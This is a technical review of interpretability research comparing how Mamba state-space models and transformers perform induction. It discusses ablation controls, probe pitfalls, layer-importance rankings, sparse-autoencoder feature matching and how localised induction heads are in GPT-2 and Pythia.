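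The researchers tested whether the units with this signature are the ones that matter at boundaries. They used Mamba-1 models with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba-2 models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion. A unit counted as a start specialist if its step-size signal passed a threshold for the start marker and for no other class of token. They suppressed all the specialists at once, measured how much the model's loss rose on the first eight tokens after a boundary, and compared this rise with the effect of suppressing 30 random sets of the same size. They measured loss in nats, where a rise of 1 nat means the probability of the right token falls, on average, by a factor of about 2.7.

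In Mamba-1, the channels with the signature do matter. Suppressing these specialists raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than suppressing random channels in the smaller model, and by 2.13 nats more in the larger one. But 29 percent of the larger model's channels are specialists, so this hardly localises the induction behaviour. Mamba-2 allows a sharper test, because only 254 of the 5,120 heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model are specialists.

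### Two sets of heads with similar effects

For Mamba-2, the researchers also suppressed an equally large set of heads chosen simply for their high activation. In the larger model, this set had only 13 of its 254 heads in common with the specialists. The table shows how much more the loss rose than it did for random sets of the same size, in nats:

| Heads suppressed | Number (1.3B / 2.7B) | After start marker, 1.3B | After start marker, 2.7B | Predicting newlines, 1.3B | Predicting newlines, 2.7B |
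|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 251 / 254 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 6.79 |
| High-activation heads | 251 / 254 | 3.22 | 2.40 | 8.24 | 7.34 |
| Heads in both sets | 11 / 13 | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | 240 / 241 | −1.11 | 0.82 | −1.29 | 6.58 |
| High-activation heads without the shared heads | 240 / 241 | 2.01 | −0.16 | 3.53 | 1.68 |

The high-activation heads did at least as much damage as the specialists in every column. Someone who started with them would have found an equally convincing "circuit" made almost entirely of other heads.

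In the smaller model, the specialists' effect came from the 11 heads they shared with the high-activation set, since ablating the other 240 specialists did less damage than ablating random heads. In the larger model, ablating the 13 shared heads alone raised the loss after the start marker by 1.26 nats, and ablating the remaining high-activation heads did no more damage than ablating random ones. The two sets may therefore look interchangeable there because of the few heads they share. Newlines in the larger model were the only case where ablating the unshared heads from either set did more damage than ablating random heads, and the unshared specialists had about four times the effect of the unshared high-activation heads.

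The evidence for fully separate alternative circuits is thus weaker than an overlap of 13 in 254 suggests. The original inference fails either way, because the signature picked out 254 heads, and either a few of them produce much of the behaviour or heads outside the set also matter.

### Step size and output

The specialist heads' signature is a large step size, but perturbing the input-dependent part of their step sizes changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In terms of probability, the first change is a factor of at most about 1.2, and the second is a factor of roughly 4.5 to 1,500.

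The comparison is uneven because suppressing a head's output removes everything the head contributes, including information unrelated to boundaries. It doesn't prove that step sizes at boundaries are irrelevant, but it rules out attributing the damage from the second intervention to the property that identified the heads. For induction, the same mistake would be to find channels with large step sizes at B1+1, zero their output everywhere, and conclude that the large step sizes store the pair.

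The researchers fixed their main predictions in advance but added two comparisons during revision, one of alternative head sets and one of step size with output. The results of those two comparisons therefore deserve replication more than the rest.

### A change of interpretation

The first version of the study gave a neater account of Mamba-2. Besides the specialists, it described "dual" heads, which respond to exactly two classes of token and make up between a quarter and just over a third of all heads. It proposed that the dual heads detect boundaries and the specialists act on those boundaries.

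Part of the case for treating the dual heads as a separate group of detectors was that they respond to the start marker and to newlines in nearly the same way. The cosine similarity between the two responses, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.9 for the dual heads and 0.54 or less for the specialists. But the researchers had selected the dual heads for being active on two classes, which made a high similarity likely. After a reviewer raised this circularity, they tested random heads matched for number and depth, which scored 0.82 and 0.86 in the two models. Heads that respond to three or more classes scored as high as the dual heads. Most heads that are active at boundaries showed the same pattern, so it could not distinguish a separate group of detectors.

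The first version also reported that, under one intervention, the dual heads had 4.8 to 6.4 times the specialists' effect. But there are 3 to 7 times as many dual heads as specialists, and the effect per head was about the same. With other thresholds for what counts as a response, the ratio fell as low as 1.02.

The dual heads do matter, but removing one set of heads at a time obscures how. In the larger model, suppressing the dual heads alone *lowered* the loss on newlines by 0.87 nats. Suppressing the specialists alone raised it by 7.50, and suppressing both raised it by 9.36. The dual heads seem to hurt newline prediction while the specialists are active and help once the specialists are suppressed, much as backup components do in transformers. This pattern may depend on the text, since these figures come from Wikipedia articles. On a more mixed collection, the dual heads were slightly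 more important for newlines than random heads, rather than less.

### From 30 out of 30 to none

The researchers then tested the models on a task much closer to induction, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a long text. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, both of the largest models succeeded in all 30 trials, but they failed in all 30 after the researchers suppressed the specialists.

| Units suppressed | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
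|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Start specialists | 0% | 0% |
| Random units, same number | 100% | 100% |
| Non-specialists with the strongest step-size signals, same number | 0% | 100% |
| Dual heads | not reported | 40% |

The specialists look essential in both models when compared with random units, but only in Mamba-2 when compared with other units that have strong step-size signals. In Mamba-1, ablating a completely different set of channels destroys retrieval just as thoroughly, so the specialists cannot be the only channels that retrieval depends on. This is the study's clearest case of non-uniqueness, and it occurs in the type of model where the signature had seemed to work best.

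This problem is also relevant to the channel ablations by Bajaj and colleagues, which used only random channels as controls. Their two pure SSMs were both Mamba-1 models, and in Mamba-1 2.8B a control of this kind did not detect the problem at all.

A fall from 30 to 0 is also hard to interpret because the models may have lost more than retrieval. After the ablation, the average loss on the answer was 8.7 nats per token in Mamba-1 and 9.7 in Mamba-2. The hidden item in this kind of test is usually a number. If a model could no longer retrieve the number but still predicted that some number came next, guessing evenly among the 1,000 possible three-digit tokens would give a loss of about 6.9 nats per token. The loss would be lower if the tokens were shorter. Both models had higher losses than this, which suggests that the ablation disrupted their predictions more generally.

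### Readable information and needed information

A signature can also be information that researchers can decode from a network's internal values. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to predict some fact about the text from those values. If it succeeds, the values contain the fact, but the model may not use it. Researchers often then delete the direction in the network's activity that the probe relies on and check whether the model gets worse.

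Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this deletion does not remove the information. In small networks he trained on formal tasks such as parity (tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the old one. For a four-layer Mamba, accuracy was 98.7 percent before the deletion and 98.8 percent after.

Suppose a layer holds the identity of B in two channels, and the probe uses one of them. Deleting that channel leaves the other copy intact. The model fails if later layers use the deleted copy and is unaffected if they use the other. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs the identity of B at that point, because the information was still available in the other channel.

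Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no new probe succeeds, and to compare the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. In a Mamba-130M fine-tuned on parity, deleting a single direction had almost no effect on accuracy. Deleting 256 of the 768 directions removed 89 percent of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random directions removed about 1 percent. Even repeated deletion was often incomplete, since probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs on pretrained models. In one small Mamba, no new linear probe could detect the parity after 23 directions were deleted, yet the model still solved the task. It may have kept the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

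The methods can also point to different layers. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M to track how deeply brackets are nested, and got these results:

| Method | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 23 | Highest accuracy, 99.0% |
| Deleting the probe's direction | 23 | Accuracy falls by 0.7 points |
| Deleting the probe's direction | 19 | Largest effect, a fall of 46.3 points |
| Patching the residual stream | 22 | Recovers 98.4% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs |

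None of these results identifies the layer that computes the depth. Layer 23 is the last layer, and the depth can be easy to decode from a late layer because earlier layers have already computed it. Patching the residual stream at layer 22 has a similar weakness, since it also carries over what earlier layers computed. The effect at layer 19 shows that the model is sensitive to one direction there, but the effect varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

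A probe for B at A2 would probably have the same problem in induction. It should be most accurate after the model has retrieved B, so it could point to the final layers of Mamba-130M even if layer 17 did all of the retrieval.

Jiang also found that a component's importance depends heavily on the task. A small Mamba without its short convolution scored 12.6 points lower at combining permutations of three objects and 6.8 points lower on parity, but its score on the bracket task did not change significantly. Evidence that the convolution joins key and value in recall therefore has to come from recall tasks.

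In Mamba, an experimenter can also mistakenly train a probe on one quantity and intervene on another. A Mamba layer in common software returns its output and the residual stream as separate values, and the returned stream does not yet include that output. The mismatch occurs when someone trains the probe on the returned stream but intervenes on the sum. Jiang measured the relative difference between the returned stream and the sum at 31 percent in the middle of the network and over 90 percent at either end.

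### Rankings that disagree

If different measures of importance captured the same property, they should rank the same layers highly. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared two common measures on ten tasks: the rise in loss when the model skips a layer, and how much the layer's weights change during fine-tuning on the task.

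In Mamba-130M, the rank correlation between how much harm skipping a layer did and how much fine-tuning changed that layer was only 0.22. It was between 0.22 and 0.28 in three larger Mamba models. Skipping layers did the most harm near the two ends of the network, whereas fine-tuning changed the middle layers most. In transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the correlation averaged −0.39, so skipping the layers that changed most tended to do less harm.

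Skipping a layer shows how much the model currently depends on it, while the weight changes show where training most easily adds something new. Neither measure is specific to one behaviour, so a component can look minor on average and still be the one that a particular behaviour, such as induction, depends on. In the hybrid Zamba2-2.7B, skipping the attention blocks accounted for only 10 percent of the total ablation damage, less than their 17 percent share of the layers. Yet Bick and colleagues found that a few attention heads did most of the retrieval in the larger Zamba2-7B.

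Measures of the same phenomenon can also disagree. In the state-sink study, the researchers compared their specialists with the top 10 percent of units on each of four other measures of sink strength. The overlap, as a share of all the units in either set, was between 7 and 15 percent, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The researchers had predicted that it would exceed 40 percent for at least three of the measures.

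### The layer 20 bottleneck

A dramatic ablation effect can mislead, as with the bottleneck that *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* identifies in layer 20 of Mamba-130M. The paper traces much of this bottleneck to the learned per-channel constants in the layer's step-size formula. These constants are the same for every text, so they cannot store the fact that "seven" followed "lamp" in a particular text.

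Removing the constants could still ruin the layer's memory. The researchers put typical step sizes at 0.01 to 0.1. Without the constants, if the rest of the sum is small, the step size rises to about softplus(0), or 0.69. For a state entry with a = −1, the share retained at each token then falls from 90–99 percent to 50 percent, leaving only 0.1 percent after ten tokens. This would impair any behaviour that relies on the layer's memory, whatever the memory contains.

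The selection within the layer is also very broad. The researchers looked for dimensions whose activity varies strongly with the step size, but 668 of the 768 (87 percent) qualified, which does little to narrow the search. For 435 of these, zeroing that dimension alone lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2 percent. In a separate analysis, they found no group of dimensions that was sufficient by itself and concluded that Mamba's computation is distributed, which fits poorly with the idea of a single bottleneck.

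They report similar bottlenecks in larger models, including one at layer 40 of Mamba-370M. Its stated depth, 83.3 percent of 48 layers, would make it the fortieth layer, or layer 39 when counting from zero, which is the layer Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found for copying names. However, the paper's figure for Mamba-130M follows the other convention, so the two layers may be adjacent instead. If they are the same layer, it may matter for text in general as well as for copying names.

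The study also includes a short analysis of induction that relies on a signature alone. The researchers fed Mamba repeated sequences, found that its states at matching positions were very similar, and took this as evidence that the model recognises the repetition. But a state is a fading sum of recent inputs, so two positions that follow the same tokens will tend to have similar states even if no later computation uses the similarity. The states also grew larger as the context repeated, but accumulating more input could be enough to cause this. To connect either observation to induction, the researchers would have needed to change the states and measure the effect on the prediction of B.

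### Checks for an induction claim

These cases suggest four checks for any claim that a component of an SSM produces induction: comparing the component with matched controls, searching for alternative sets of components, intervening at more than one point, and restoring the component as well as removing it. The claim that layer 17 of Mamba-130M stores the pair is the best one to test this way, because Wang and colleagues reached it by patching rather than from a signature.

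Controls should match the chosen units in number and, when the intervention zeroes them, in strength of activity. Layer 17 passes this check. Wang and colleagues applied the same patch to every other layer, which is more thorough than sampling a few at random. Matching for strength matters less here because they swapped one token for another instead of zeroing units.

The sweep does not rule out alternatives to layer 17. Replacing that layer's state sharply lowers the score of B, so the other layers cannot fully make up for the loss. But the sweep replaced the state of only one layer at a time. Layers 12 and 20 had smaller effects individually, and replacing them together or with other layers might lower the score by a similar amount. If the model still predicted B after the states of every layer except 17 were replaced, the case for a single site would be much stronger.

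Patching at three intervention points (the state, the input to the state and the input to the convolution) identified the same layer and the same stored pair. In the state-sink study, by contrast, the step size and the output gave very different results. But all three points concern storage, and the retrieval step at A2 remains untested.

The other gap is that Wang and colleagues reported only the loss of B, not whether the behaviour can be restored. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso showed for layer 39 that unblocking the layer brings back much of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' design could test restoration without a new kind of run, because inserting the "nine" state into the "seven" run removes one answer and supplies the other. If layer 17's state is enough to determine the prediction, "nine" should then score higher than "seven".

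## How far Mamba's mechanism matches transformer induction heads

Wang and colleagues patched Mamba-130M and concluded that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. "The same" could refer to the behaviour, the steps that produce it, the kind of component that performs each step, or how localised those components are in the network. Two models could both join a key to its value and look the value up later, but one might do so in a single layer and the other in fifty heads at many depths. So far the match is good for the basic behaviour, fairly good for the steps, poor for the components and unsettled for localisation.

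### Behaviour

The four transformers and three recurrent models in the repeated-anchor test from *Beyond Semantics* all showed induction behaviour. Bajaj and colleagues found no preference for early or late successors that consistently separated transformers from SSMs.

Transformers also differ from one another. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, a second study from the same group, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave transformers 500 common words in random order and then repeated the word from the middle of the list. Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. The base version of Mistral favoured the repeated word, and Llama showed only a slight preference for that next word. Some differences in behaviour between Mamba and a given transformer are therefore no larger than those between two transformers.

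The overlapping episodes in *Beyond Semantics* are a harder test, and they do separate the architectures. Matching only the last token of the prompt leaves five possible answers, so the model must also match the token before it. The four transformers and the hybrid RecurrentGemma usually gave the right answer the highest probability. Mamba-130M and Falcon-Mamba-7B were less reliable, especially for passages near the end of the prompt. Size cannot fully explain this difference, because Falcon-Mamba is about as large as the transformers.

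Mamba's design does not rule out matching two tokens. The short convolution at the end of the prompt covers both tokens of the cue. In the original passage, a four-token convolution one position after the answer covers the same two tokens and the answer. The trained models may make little use of this ability.

### Steps

Wang and colleagues argue that both architectures perform induction in the same steps. In their account, the model mixes information about the previous token, A, into the current token, B, and stores the result so that A acts as the key to B. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B. Transformers use a pair of attention heads for these steps, while Mamba-130M uses the convolution and state in layer 17.

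One objection is that the two models do this in a different order. Mamba merges A and B before the pair enters its long-range memory and needs only one layer, while a transformer needs two attention layers. Whether this difference is fundamental depends on why attention needs the second layer.

### Why one attention layer struggles

A single head at A2 has nothing to match at B1 because, as Muşat and colleagues note, the two positions initially have no information in common. A very large layer could get around this, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that the cost grows with the length of the text. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, m numbers per vector and p bits per number solves induction on sequences of n tokens, then

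h × m × p ≥ a constant × n

A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with a precision that grows like log n.

The proof turns the layer into a way of sending messages. Suppose Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If Alice can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits, because Bob might need any of them. Now suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third. Together they write

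0 **1** 0 **0** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

The bold tokens are Alice's. Bob fills the slot before each one, putting a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that does induction outputs whatever followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each earlier token's contribution to the output depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of the bold tokens without knowing Bob's choice. For each head, she sends Bob a weighted average, which is a vector of m numbers, and the logarithm of the total weight. Bob adds the contributions of the other tokens, computes the layer's output and reads off the bit. The message takes about h × m × p bits. This must be at least proportional to k, which is about half the sequence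 length.

A short convolution invalidates this argument. If the key vector at each position also depends on the previous token, the contribution of the third bold token depends on both Alice's bit and Bob's question mark. Neither Alice nor Bob can compute it alone, so the sum no longer splits into two parts.

The same sequence is easy for a recurrent model that combines neighbouring tokens. It only has to remember which token last followed each of the three symbols, which takes a few bits however long the sequence is. A one-layer transformer has trouble even though it keeps every earlier token available, so its problem is a lack of access to pairs. With a large vocabulary and many pairs, the recurrent model's fixed-size state runs into the storage limits that also make Mamba poor at copying long texts.

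The theorem does not fully explain why ordinary one-layer models fail. With 16-bit numbers, a layer the size of GPT-2 small's has h × m × p = 12 × 768 × 16, or about 147,000, while the model reads at most 1,024 tokens. The proof does not specify the constant, but the bound is unlikely to constrain a model of this size. Training probably adds another difficulty, since a solution may exist but be hard to find.

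### Adding the previous token to the key

Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer transformers acquire in-context learning when each head can blend neighbouring key vectors. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later tested induction itself, using a transformer in which each head can mix a token's key and value vectors with those of the previous token. With this change, a one-layer model learned induction perfectly, while an ordinary one-layer model of the same size struggled. An ordinary two-layer model also learned it, but with twice as many parameters.

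In a simplified analysis, the paper shows that learning induction amounts to taking the key entirely from the previous token and the value entirely from the current one. Koren and colleagues' hand-built Mamba layer does the same, storing the current token with the previous token as its key.

In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) let small one-layer models mix information about the previous token into the key vectors, the query vectors or both. Accuracy was 94.9 percent with the change to the keys alone, 81.1 percent with the change to both, and below chance with the change to the queries alone. This makes sense in a sequence such as "lamp seven violet cord … lamp". The key at "seven" gains information about "lamp", the token the model has to match, while the query at the second "lamp" gains information about an unrelated word.

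The benefit depends on the task and the size of the model. On a different small-scale induction task, ordinary attention did best at every depth Maitra and colleagues tried, and reached 99 percent accuracy within 500 training steps. In a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters, induction emerged in all three training runs with the best setting of their method, after 717 steps on average. Without the method, induction emerged in two of three runs, after about 2,700 steps. A deep transformer can learn induction without a built-in shift but may learn it faster with one.

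These results answer much of the objection to Wang and colleagues. A standard transformer needs a second attention layer for induction because its attention has no built-in shift. If a transformer with that shift still performs induction without the second layer, the number of layers cannot define the mechanism. In this respect, layer 17 of Mamba-130M is closer to a single attention layer with shifted keys than to the usual pair of heads.

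The match is better established for storage than for retrieval. In transformers, researchers can observe an induction head at A2 attending to B1. Nobody has tested the retrieval step in layer 17 of Mamba-130M, and that layer might form its query in a way that has no counterpart in the transformer's two-head circuit.

### Components

The parts that perform these steps have little in common. The convolution applies the same four weights per channel to every text, whereas a previous-token head computes new weights for each text and learns during training to give most weight to the preceding position. The SSM state has to store a pair before anything in the text indicates that A will return, while an induction head can search all earlier positions once A has returned.

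This makes it hard to use the same measurements in both architectures. Researchers usually identify induction heads with an induction score. They feed the model a random sequence twice and average the attention that the head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence. One could calculate the same score from Mamba's hidden attention matrices, but it would measure the weight on B1, while layer 17 stores the pair at B1+1. The unmodified score could therefore miss the layer that matters most. Moving the target one position later would fix this for layer 17, but not for a model that stores the pair elsewhere.

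In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj and colleagues call Mamba's high-scoring channels "functionally analogous" to induction heads, because removing either impairs the same behaviour. This is a weak form of similarity, since removing a convolution and removing an attention head could both impair induction even if the two worked in different ways.

### Features in Pythia and Mamba

Two networks can also resemble each other in what they represent. Wang and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size that uses the same tokeniser and was trained on the same text. Almost no individual neurons in one model behaved like any in the other, so the researchers instead trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many respond to something recognisable,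 such as digits or website addresses.

They trained one autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer, with 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated with it most strongly. To put the result in context, they repeated the search with a second Pythia model and with new autoencoders for the original one:

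| Features compared with those of Pythia-160M | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M, trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model had an average correlation of 0.81, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 1. Comparing Pythia with a newly trained Pythia lowered the average by 0.05, and comparing it with Mamba lowered it by only another 0.02. The search may have slightly raised Mamba's average, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

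Many of these close matches are unsurprising. Features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to individual tokens, such as a particular word ending or punctuation mark, which any language model has to represent. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so this drop is not specific to Mamba.

Similar features in the two models do not prove that their circuits are similar. A correlation shows that two features are active on the same tokens, but not how each network computes or uses them. For example, both models could have a feature at A2 that means "the next token is probably seven", and the two features could correlate perfectly even though an attention head produced one and an SSM state produced the other.

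The autoencoders also covered only the residual stream between layers. Layer 17 keeps the pair inside its own state until A2, so the comparison missed the stored association. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how similar the circuits are. The feature results make it plausible that the two models supply similar information to their induction mechanisms, but provide little evidence about the mechanisms themselves.

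### How localised induction is in transformers

Induction in some small transformers trained for research is well described as one previous-token head working with one induction head. Comparisons with Mamba often assume this of transformers in general, but larger ones have many induction heads, and removing the most obvious ones often leaves much of the behaviour intact.

The most detailed figures come from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), whose single author was not part of the group that studied Mamba. Wang used the weights of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, to measure how well the directions each head writes to line up with those each later head reads from. A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the heads with the highest induction scores.

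To measure induction, the study used a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40. Wang then applied mean ablation to selected heads:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Share of the induction gain lost |
|---|---|---|
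| Highest-scoring induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Whole community except the five induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |
| Random heads, matched by layer (median) | 30 | 1.9% |

The five induction heads account for much of the behaviour, but not all of it. In the weights, the previous-token head has the strongest connection to the key vectors of all five, yet removing it alone eliminates only 1.9 percent of the gain. Removing the other 24 heads without it eliminates 13.5 percent, while removing all 25 together eliminates 72.9 percent. Several heads must therefore be able to supply the information that the standard account assigns to one.

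These 25 heads may support induction without performing it themselves, by bringing A's identity to B1. Removing them all would then leave the induction heads with nothing to match. This would also explain why the losses from removing the 5 heads and from removing the other 25 add up to more than 100 percent, since breaking either step of a two-step process can ruin the result.

The pattern varies widely between models:

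| Model | Attention heads | Loss without the top five induction heads | Loss without the community (its size) | Loss without as many random heads from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |

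Removing the top five heads has little effect in GPT-2 medium and large, but five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and a head with a high induction score may not be important. The communities in GPT-2 large and Pythia-2.8B are also too big to localise induction behaviour very precisely. In GPT-2 large, removing the community made the repeated block harder to predict than the first one, which explains why the model lost more than 100 percent of its gain and suggests wider damage. A sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, was so fragile that removing random heads from outside the community eliminated 63.5 percent of its gain.

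Induction can also be spread over many heads but depend on a few directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, Wang deleted two of the 768 directions, chosen because they mainly carry information about position. This removed 92.3 percent of the induction gain, compared with 0.2 percent for two random directions. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, so the damage was not confined to induction. In three Pythia models, the same method removed 86 to 96 percent of the gain but raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, which nearly destroys the model. The GPT-2 small result is therefore better evidence that induction depends on a few shared directions.

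### Depth and reliance in transformers

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues tested transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four model families. They removed heads in order of their induction scores and measured the models' preference for the word that had followed the repeated word earlier. Removing heads from only the upper half or only the lower half of the network reduced this preference less than removing the same number across all layers. Both halves must therefore contain heads that contribute to it, though the test doesn't show how many.

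The successor's probability fell unevenly as more heads were removed. In the base version of Gemma, it was 7.1 percent in the intact model, 5.3 percent with the top 20 heads removed, and only 0.2 percent with the top 30 removed. Removing 30 random heads left it at 2.2 percent. Some of the top heads can apparently compensate for the loss of others until too few are left.

The researchers also gave the models lists of 14 letters and asked them to repeat each list in order. After recalling one letter, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B recalled the correct next letter with probability 0.98. Removing the 50 of its 1,024 heads chosen for their induction scores lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Induction heads therefore matter as a group even in a model of this size.

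Training can change how strongly a transformer shows the signature of induction heads without making it depend on them more. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained transformers of three sizes, using equal compute for models of the same size. They trained some only on natural text and others also on copying exercises, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The exercises were frequent at first and became rarer until training ended.

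In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network. To test whether the models relied on these heads, Sabry and Belz removed the highest-scoring 2 percent in each layer, which in models this small means one head per layer. They measured the change in accuracy on 19 simple tasks learned from examples, such as capitalising a word:

| Model size | Natural text, top heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | With copying exercises, top heads removed | With copying exercises, random heads removed |
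|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing the top heads damaged the model trained only on natural text more than the one also trained on the exercises. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produced a few heads the model relied on, while the exercises produced more redundant ones.

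Comparison with the random removals weakens the case. In the 0.5-billion-parameter models, the gap between removing top heads and removing random ones was 14.1 points with the exercises and 10.4 points without them, the reverse of the claimed pattern. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text also had the stronger early induction heads, so a stronger signature went with greater reliance. Only the smallest models clearly combine a stronger signature with less reliance, but their measurements are noisy, since removing random heads improved the natural-text model by 17 percent. The tasks also involved more than induction. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge how localised induction is by counting high-scoring heads.

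### Comparing localisation in Mamba and transformers

Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M are the fairest pair to compare because they share a tokeniser and training text and are close in size. In Mamba-130M, one layer's state has by far the largest direct effect. Pythia-160M's five highest-scoring induction heads are in three different layers, and removing all five leaves 40 percent of the induction gain. Induction therefore appears to be concentrated in fewer layers in Mamba-130M than in Pythia-160M.

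However, the two results use different units and measures. An attention head is a much smaller unit than a Mamba layer, and no published experiment shows how many of layer 17's channels store the pair. The Mamba study measured only direct effects on B's logit, while the Pythia study let the rest of the network respond and measured the loss on a whole repeated block.

The components also sit at different relative depths in the two models. Wang and colleagues found that the best match for a Pythia-160M feature tends to be about twice as many layers into Mamba-130M, which is twice as deep. Mamba's layer 17 should therefore correspond to layer 8 or 9 of Pythia. Only one of Pythia's five top induction heads is there, in layer 8, while two are in layer 4 and two in layer 5. The two models may develop similar features at similar relative depths but perform induction at different relative depths.

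In larger models, the difference in concentration may reverse. In multiple-choice tests by Bick and colleagues, removing heads hurt Llama-3.1-8B far more than the Mamba-2 model trained to imitate it, though the tests may have missed the SSM's most important heads. The evidence so far does not show that induction is generally more localised in one architecture than in the other.
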